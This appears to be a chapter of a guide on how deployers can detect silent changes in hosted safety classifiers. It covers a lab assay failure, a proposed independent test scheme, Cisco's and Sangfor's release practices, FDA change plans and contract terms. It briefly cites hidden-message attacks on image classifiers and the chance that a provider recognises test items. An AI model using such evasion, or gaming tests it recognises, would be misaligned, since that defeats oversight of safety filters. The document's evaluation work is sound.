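Gentamicin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and permanently impair hearing if blood levels get too high. In *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay*, Koerbin, Liu and colleagues (2017) reconstructed how an Australian laboratory missed two errors in Roche's gentamicin test.

| | First error | Second error |
|---|---|---|
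| Size | Results 15–20% too high | Results about 20% too low |
| Cause | A problem with the calibrator, the material that sets the instrument's scale | Roche's correction for the first error, which multiplied results by 0.8 when the factor should have been 1 |
| Earliest sign found afterwards | 13 November 2015, in patient results at a second laboratory | 15 March 2017, also at the second laboratory |
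| Recall | 25 May 2016 | 20 March 2017 |
| Duration | Probably more than six months | Five months at the first laboratory |

During the first error, the laboratory's controls broke a minor rule ten times. Staff treated that rule as a warning, and the readings returned to normal when they tested again. During the second error, several controls fell below their lower limits. The laboratory was still using narrower limits from the test that had replaced Roche's in the meantime, so staff decided to keep watching.

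The proficiency scheme compared each laboratory with the median of others using the same method. The laboratory's results agreed well with those of other Roche users because they all had the same fault. Roche users' results as a group had moved away from those of other methods, but the laboratories probably attributed this to non-commutable samples.

The internal and external checks weren't independent either. When a new reagent lot changed the control readings, the laboratory moved the controls' targets to match if its results in the proficiency scheme were acceptable. A fault that all Roche users shared could pass that comparison, and the laboratory could then build it into its own targets. A deployer would make the same mistake if it accepted a new baseline because its provider's other customers had seen the same shift.

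Moving averages of patients' results would have revealed the first error at the laboratory in March 2016, two months before the recall. Only one of the two methods that Koerbin and colleagues tried caught the second error, at only one of the two laboratories, five days before the recall. Doctors who reviewed a year of selected patients' records had reported no harm by the time of publication.

### A scheme for safety classifiers

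A shared testing scheme for deployers could use real messages, since text doesn't degrade in transit as laboratory samples can. Deployers therefore have less reason than laboratories to compare their results only with those of other customers of the same provider.

Suppose 13 deployers, including the student chat app, join a scheme run by an organiser with no stake in any provider. Each month it sends them 400 harmful and 600 harmless messages without labels. They run the messages through their products and return the scores and the final decisions. Here are two months of invented results, with the chat app's operator among the customers of provider X:

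| Provider | Deployers | Median recall in March | Median recall in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 90% | 80% |
| Y | 4 | 88% | 89% |
| Z | 3 | 91% | 90% |

Measured against the labels, the chat app's own recall in April is 80%, below the company's 85% minimum. A peer-group comparison does not reveal this shortfall, because 80% is also the median for X's customers. April's messages were not harder to classify, since the other providers' recall barely changed. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because with 400 different harmful messages each month, the margin of error for X's drop is about 5 percentage points.

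Because the six deployers sent the same messages to the same classifier, their matching results are not six independent measurements. The organiser would learn very little about X by adding a hundred more of its customers.

Comparing providers without labels isn't enough, because they can all miss the same material. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) tested six image classifiers, four of them commercial, on 1,571 AI-generated pictures with hateful messages hidden in them as optical illusions. Several classifiers detected hardly any of the messages. A scheme that treated the providers' majority verdict as the right answer would have marked most of those misses as correct.

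#### Writing and labelling the items

The organiser can ask each deployer for about 30 harmful messages a month, including some that its classifier missed, if the deployer may lawfully share them. People who know current slang and evasion tricks can write the rest of the shared test set. Its limits on personal details and illegal material are the same as for a deployer's own set.

Three people who don't work for a provider label each message without seeing any scores. At ten seconds a message, labelling all 1,000 takes the three of them a combined total of about eight hours. Finding and writing the harmful messages will probably take much longer.

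Deployers have different policies, so the organiser needs a common one, and each deployer should declare in advance where its own differs. Some messages will remain ambiguous. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) argues that moderators resolve such cases using context as well as the written rules, so a decision can follow the rules and still disagree with the moderators' label. Its method therefore has a language model check whether the rules support a decision, instead of comparing the decision with a label. The scheme's labellers could similarly cite the rule behind each label. The organiser should report results separately for messages where the rules support either answer, and leave them out of recall.

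The scheme would be weaker at measuring false positives. With 600 harmless messages, the margin of error for a rate of 1% is 0.8 points, which is too wide to distinguish 1% from the chat app's limit of 1.5%, so the company's own 5,000 harmless messages remain the better test.

#### Sharing alarms between rounds

A monthly round can't replace daily replays. Deployers could also tell each other whenever a replay sets off an alarm, giving only the date, the model name, the region and the size of the shift, so that no replayed messages need to leave the company.

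If only one other customer has an alarm on the same day as the chat app, that is weak evidence of a change at the provider. The chat app's 12 charts produce about 20 false alarms a year. If X's five other customers each have as many, and their false alarms are independent, at least one of them will have a false alarm on about 25% of days. At least three will have one on the same day only about once in 660 days. When the chat app's alarm coincides with three others, something has almost certainly happened at the provider, though the cause might be a busy server rather than a changed classifier.

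#### Keeping the items secret

The provider has each test message once a participant sends it, so the organiser should use each message in only one round. Participants should spread the messages over two weeks and mix them with ordinary traffic. Even then, a provider could notice the same text arriving from six customers. To check for special treatment, the organiser can send a fifth of the messages through only one account per provider. If recall is higher on the widely shared messages than on the single-account ones, the provider may have recognised the test. A single round can detect only a gap of more than about 7 points, but a year of rounds lowers this threshold to about 2.

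Participants should get the labels after each round closes. Four hundred labelled harmful messages a month would be useful to a small company even if it ignored its score.

The organiser should publish recall and false-positive rates for each provider and model version, with the number of messages and the margins of error, and keep individual deployers' results private. Publishing exactly what a classifier misses would help people get past it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) withholds its detailed definitions of harm, because they contain adversarial examples that others could misuse, but publishes the format so that others can write their own. A scheme could likewise publish its method and totals immediately, but share details of a weakness only with participants and the provider until the provider has had time to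 fix it.

The organiser may also need providers' permission, because of the contract terms on benchmarking that Abraham and Bucknall found.

As of December 2026, no scheme of this kind seems to be operating publicly, although a private one could exist. One-off audits such as Hartmann and colleagues' come closest. They compare providers using independent labels, but they don't repeat the test every month or test each deployer's thresholds, code and reviewers.

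### How Cisco releases a new version

Deployers wouldn't need to detect so many changes if providers tested and announced them properly. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco updates the filters it sells to protect language models from attacks and harmful output. It acknowledges that retraining can make a model block content it used to allow, and that security companies have broken customers' systems by suddenly producing many false positives.

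Cisco's main safeguard is that nobody edits a version after its release. A new version runs beside the old one, and the company can send a customer's traffic back to the old one if something goes wrong. A new model goes through several stages over days or weeks:

1. Cisco tests it on a stored collection of prompts and compares its decisions with the current version's.
2. Staff review the differences and correct systematic errors.
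3. The new version runs in shadow mode, which means it runs beside the production version but its decisions don't take effect.
4. Cisco moves customers over gradually and keeps the old version ready.

Before promoting a version, Cisco checks for changes in recall, the share of content flagged and the false-positive rate at the operating point. These checks could catch an update that leaves AUROC unchanged but sends reviewers many more false flags.

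Shadow running would make the chat app's update B easy to spot, even though the update barely changes the daily number of flags. If both versions score the same day's messages, the provider can list every message whose result changed. The list would include 60 harmful messages that lost their flag and 10 that gained one. Reading those 70 would take about 12 minutes, and any harmless messages that changed would add to that time.

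However, the provider would have to apply the chat app's own threshold of 0.50 to find these messages. It could more simply return both versions' scores to each deployer for a few weeks, so that the deployer could run the comparison itself.

Swanda and colleagues give no figures on how many faulty versions the process has stopped. Their account shows that a commercial provider can run several versions side by side, but not how well this protects customers. Their steps for a model update don't include telling customers, even though gradual rollout can make a change harder for a deployer to recognise.

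### Change plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise foreseeable changes to a medical device in advance. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If the manufacturer describes future changes in a predetermined change control plan in its original submission, and the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Plans are optional, according to the agency's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

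Each plan has three parts, which list the planned changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks, individually and together. According to a summary of the current edition by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the changes must stay within the device's intended use, and changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

The December 2024 edition of the FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers set acceptance criteria in advance and keep test data separate from training data. They should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, which guards against a series of small losses that each look acceptable. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. Manufacturers should also use the device's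 labelling to tell users that it has a plan, what has changed and how it now performs.

Most of this would carry over to a safety classifier. A provider could publish a plan like this one, with invented limits:

| Planned change | Test before release | Limit | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on recent abuse | Old and new versions on the same labelled messages, by category and language | Recall at most 2 points below both the original and the previous version in any category | 30 days before |
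| New score scale | Both versions' scores on the same messages | The provider supplies a new threshold that restores each published false-positive rate, with recall at most 2 points lower | 30 days before |
| Narrow rule against a new attack | Stored harmless messages | At most 1 extra false flag per 10,000 | Within 24 hours after |
| New category definition | Full validation | Outside the plan, so customers have to opt in | 90 days before |

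For the chat app, the limit on emergency rules would mean about ten extra false flags a day, which its reviewers could handle.

Selling a medical device that departs from its authorised change plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can go to court to stop sales or seize the product. But a classifier provider that broke its published plan would answer only to its customers, unless other laws applied. FDA plans also cover a product with a defined medical use, whereas one classifier may screen a school app, a dating site and a bank's chatbot. The provider can't test every customer's use, so deployers would still have to run their own checks.

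Deployers also need notice before a change is released so that they can test it, which is earlier than the FDA's guidance on labelling provides. The 2024 edition advises manufacturers to update the labelling as they release each change and to leave out changes users don't have yet, because these could confuse them. The agency is still working out its approach to newer systems, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on how to regulate devices based on generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026).

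### Why providers want to update quickly and quietly

Advance notice would be a bad idea if it left people exposed to a new attack for a month. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this objection. It describes a largely automated system at the Chinese company Sangfor that retrains the company's filter whenever staff confirm a new threat. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when people did most of the work. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of the 15 new threats that required filter updates.

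One of the updates raised the share of requests for help with gambling that the filter caught from 43% to 99%, and cut the share of harmless messages it wrongly flagged in the same test from 18% to 1.5%. The starting point was low partly because the company chose threats that were getting past the filter. Still, a 30-day wait would have kept a much worse filter in service.

Fifteen threats in two months is one every four days. If the provider gave 30 days' notice of the update for each threat, customers would always have seven or eight pending updates to test, and many would stop reading the notices.

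But Sangfor's release rule also shows why customers need to hear about rapid updates. A new version may go into service if its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The system measures that fall from the previous version, so small losses could add up. Over six updates, however, scores rose on five of six general benchmarks and fell by only 0.2 points on the sixth. A single update had lowered the score on that sixth benchmark by 4 points, and later versions recovered most of the loss. In the meantime, a customer whose traffic resembled the benchmark would have had a worse filter without knowing why.

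Providers can separate urgent changes from the rest. Cisco already does this by releasing simple text-matching rules quickly and retrained models slowly, because the effect of a rule is easier to predict. A provider could release a narrow rule the same day, tell customers within 24 hours, and cover the new threat in its next scheduled model. An emergency model may be worth the risk for attacks too varied for a rule to catch, but customers would then need prompt notice even more.

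Secrecy is a weaker reason for a provider not to announce a change, because a useful notice doesn't have to describe the trick that the new version blocks. It can give the time, the version, the affected categories and the measured change in recall and false positives. Attackers will find out anyway when their messages stop getting through, and without a notice the deployer may find out after they do. The provider can withhold the technical details until it retires the old version, since they could tell attackers which trick still works on customers who haven't moved to the new one.

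Old versions also cost money to run, and the provider has to keep them secure. These are good reasons not to support every version for years, but weak reasons to refuse a one-month overlap. The chat app's full replay takes nine minutes, and labelling 5,000 fresh harmless messages to retest a threshold takes about 14 hours. Thirty days leaves time for a second attempt if the first threshold fails. During the overlap, the provider should apply emergency rules to both versions, so that customers don't have to choose between a tested model and protection from a new attack.

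The easiest improvement is for providers to include a version identifier in every response. The identifier has to change whenever the provider changes anything that could alter a score or a flag. That includes the software around the model, since Tuteliq's release changed decisions without changing the model. The identifier shouldn't change for any other reason, or it would cause constant false alarms, as OpenAI's system fingerprint would have done in Zhu and Zhang's study.

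With a reliable identifier, the chat app's company could run a full replay as soon as it received a new value. It would have known about update B within 20 minutes, after less than one extra miss on average, instead of after a week and about 350 extra misses. The company would still need scheduled replays, because a provider could forget to change the identifier.

### Terms to ask for

A deployer could give its lawyer these terms as a starting point:

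- Every response will include a version identifier, which will change whenever the provider alters the model, score scale, flag cut-offs, category definitions or surrounding software, and at no other time.
- The provider will email the customer at least 30 days before a planned change. The notice will name the new version and the affected categories, and give recall and false-positive rates for both versions on the same test messages.
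- The customer may test the new version during the notice period and keep using the old one for 30 days after the new one becomes the default.
- In an emergency, the provider may release a change limited to the new threat without advance notice, but will notify the customer within 24 hours.
- If the service returns incorrect scores, the provider will report when the fault began and ended, which categories it affected and in which direction, and will rescore the affected messages free of charge.
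- The customer may resend stored messages to test the service and share the results with an independent testing scheme.
- The provider will not train on any content the customer sends.
- The customer may leave without penalty if a new version fails the performance limits attached to the contract.

The term on training covers all content because, if it covered only test messages, the customer would have to mark them and the provider could then recognise the test.

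A small customer will probably get few of these terms through negotiation. The chat app sends 100,000 messages a day, 0.02% of Perspective API's daily volume in 2021, so a large provider has little reason to write it a special contract with individual performance limits, free rescoring or a private extension of an old version. The customer has a better chance of getting features that the provider can give everyone at little cost, such as a version identifier, an email list for changes and a dated model name. In 2024, AWS gave Rekognition's video customers time to test a new model, so large providers sometimes offer an overlap without individual contracts.

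The company has the most influence over a provider before it signs up. It can ask each provider in writing what a pinned version keeps fixed, how long that version will stay available and how the provider announces changes, and count a vague answer against that provider. It can also avoid a long prepaid contract, since a small customer gains more from being free to leave than from a promise it can't afford to enforce. The company's own customers may be able to help, because a group of school districts that requires change notices from every supplier is harder to ignore than one app company.

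If no provider will offer stable versions, the company can use the openly available classifier on its own server as its main one, which lets it decide when each update happens. That classifier misses slightly more harmful messages than the hosted service normally does, and someone has to maintain the server and retrain the model when abuse changes.
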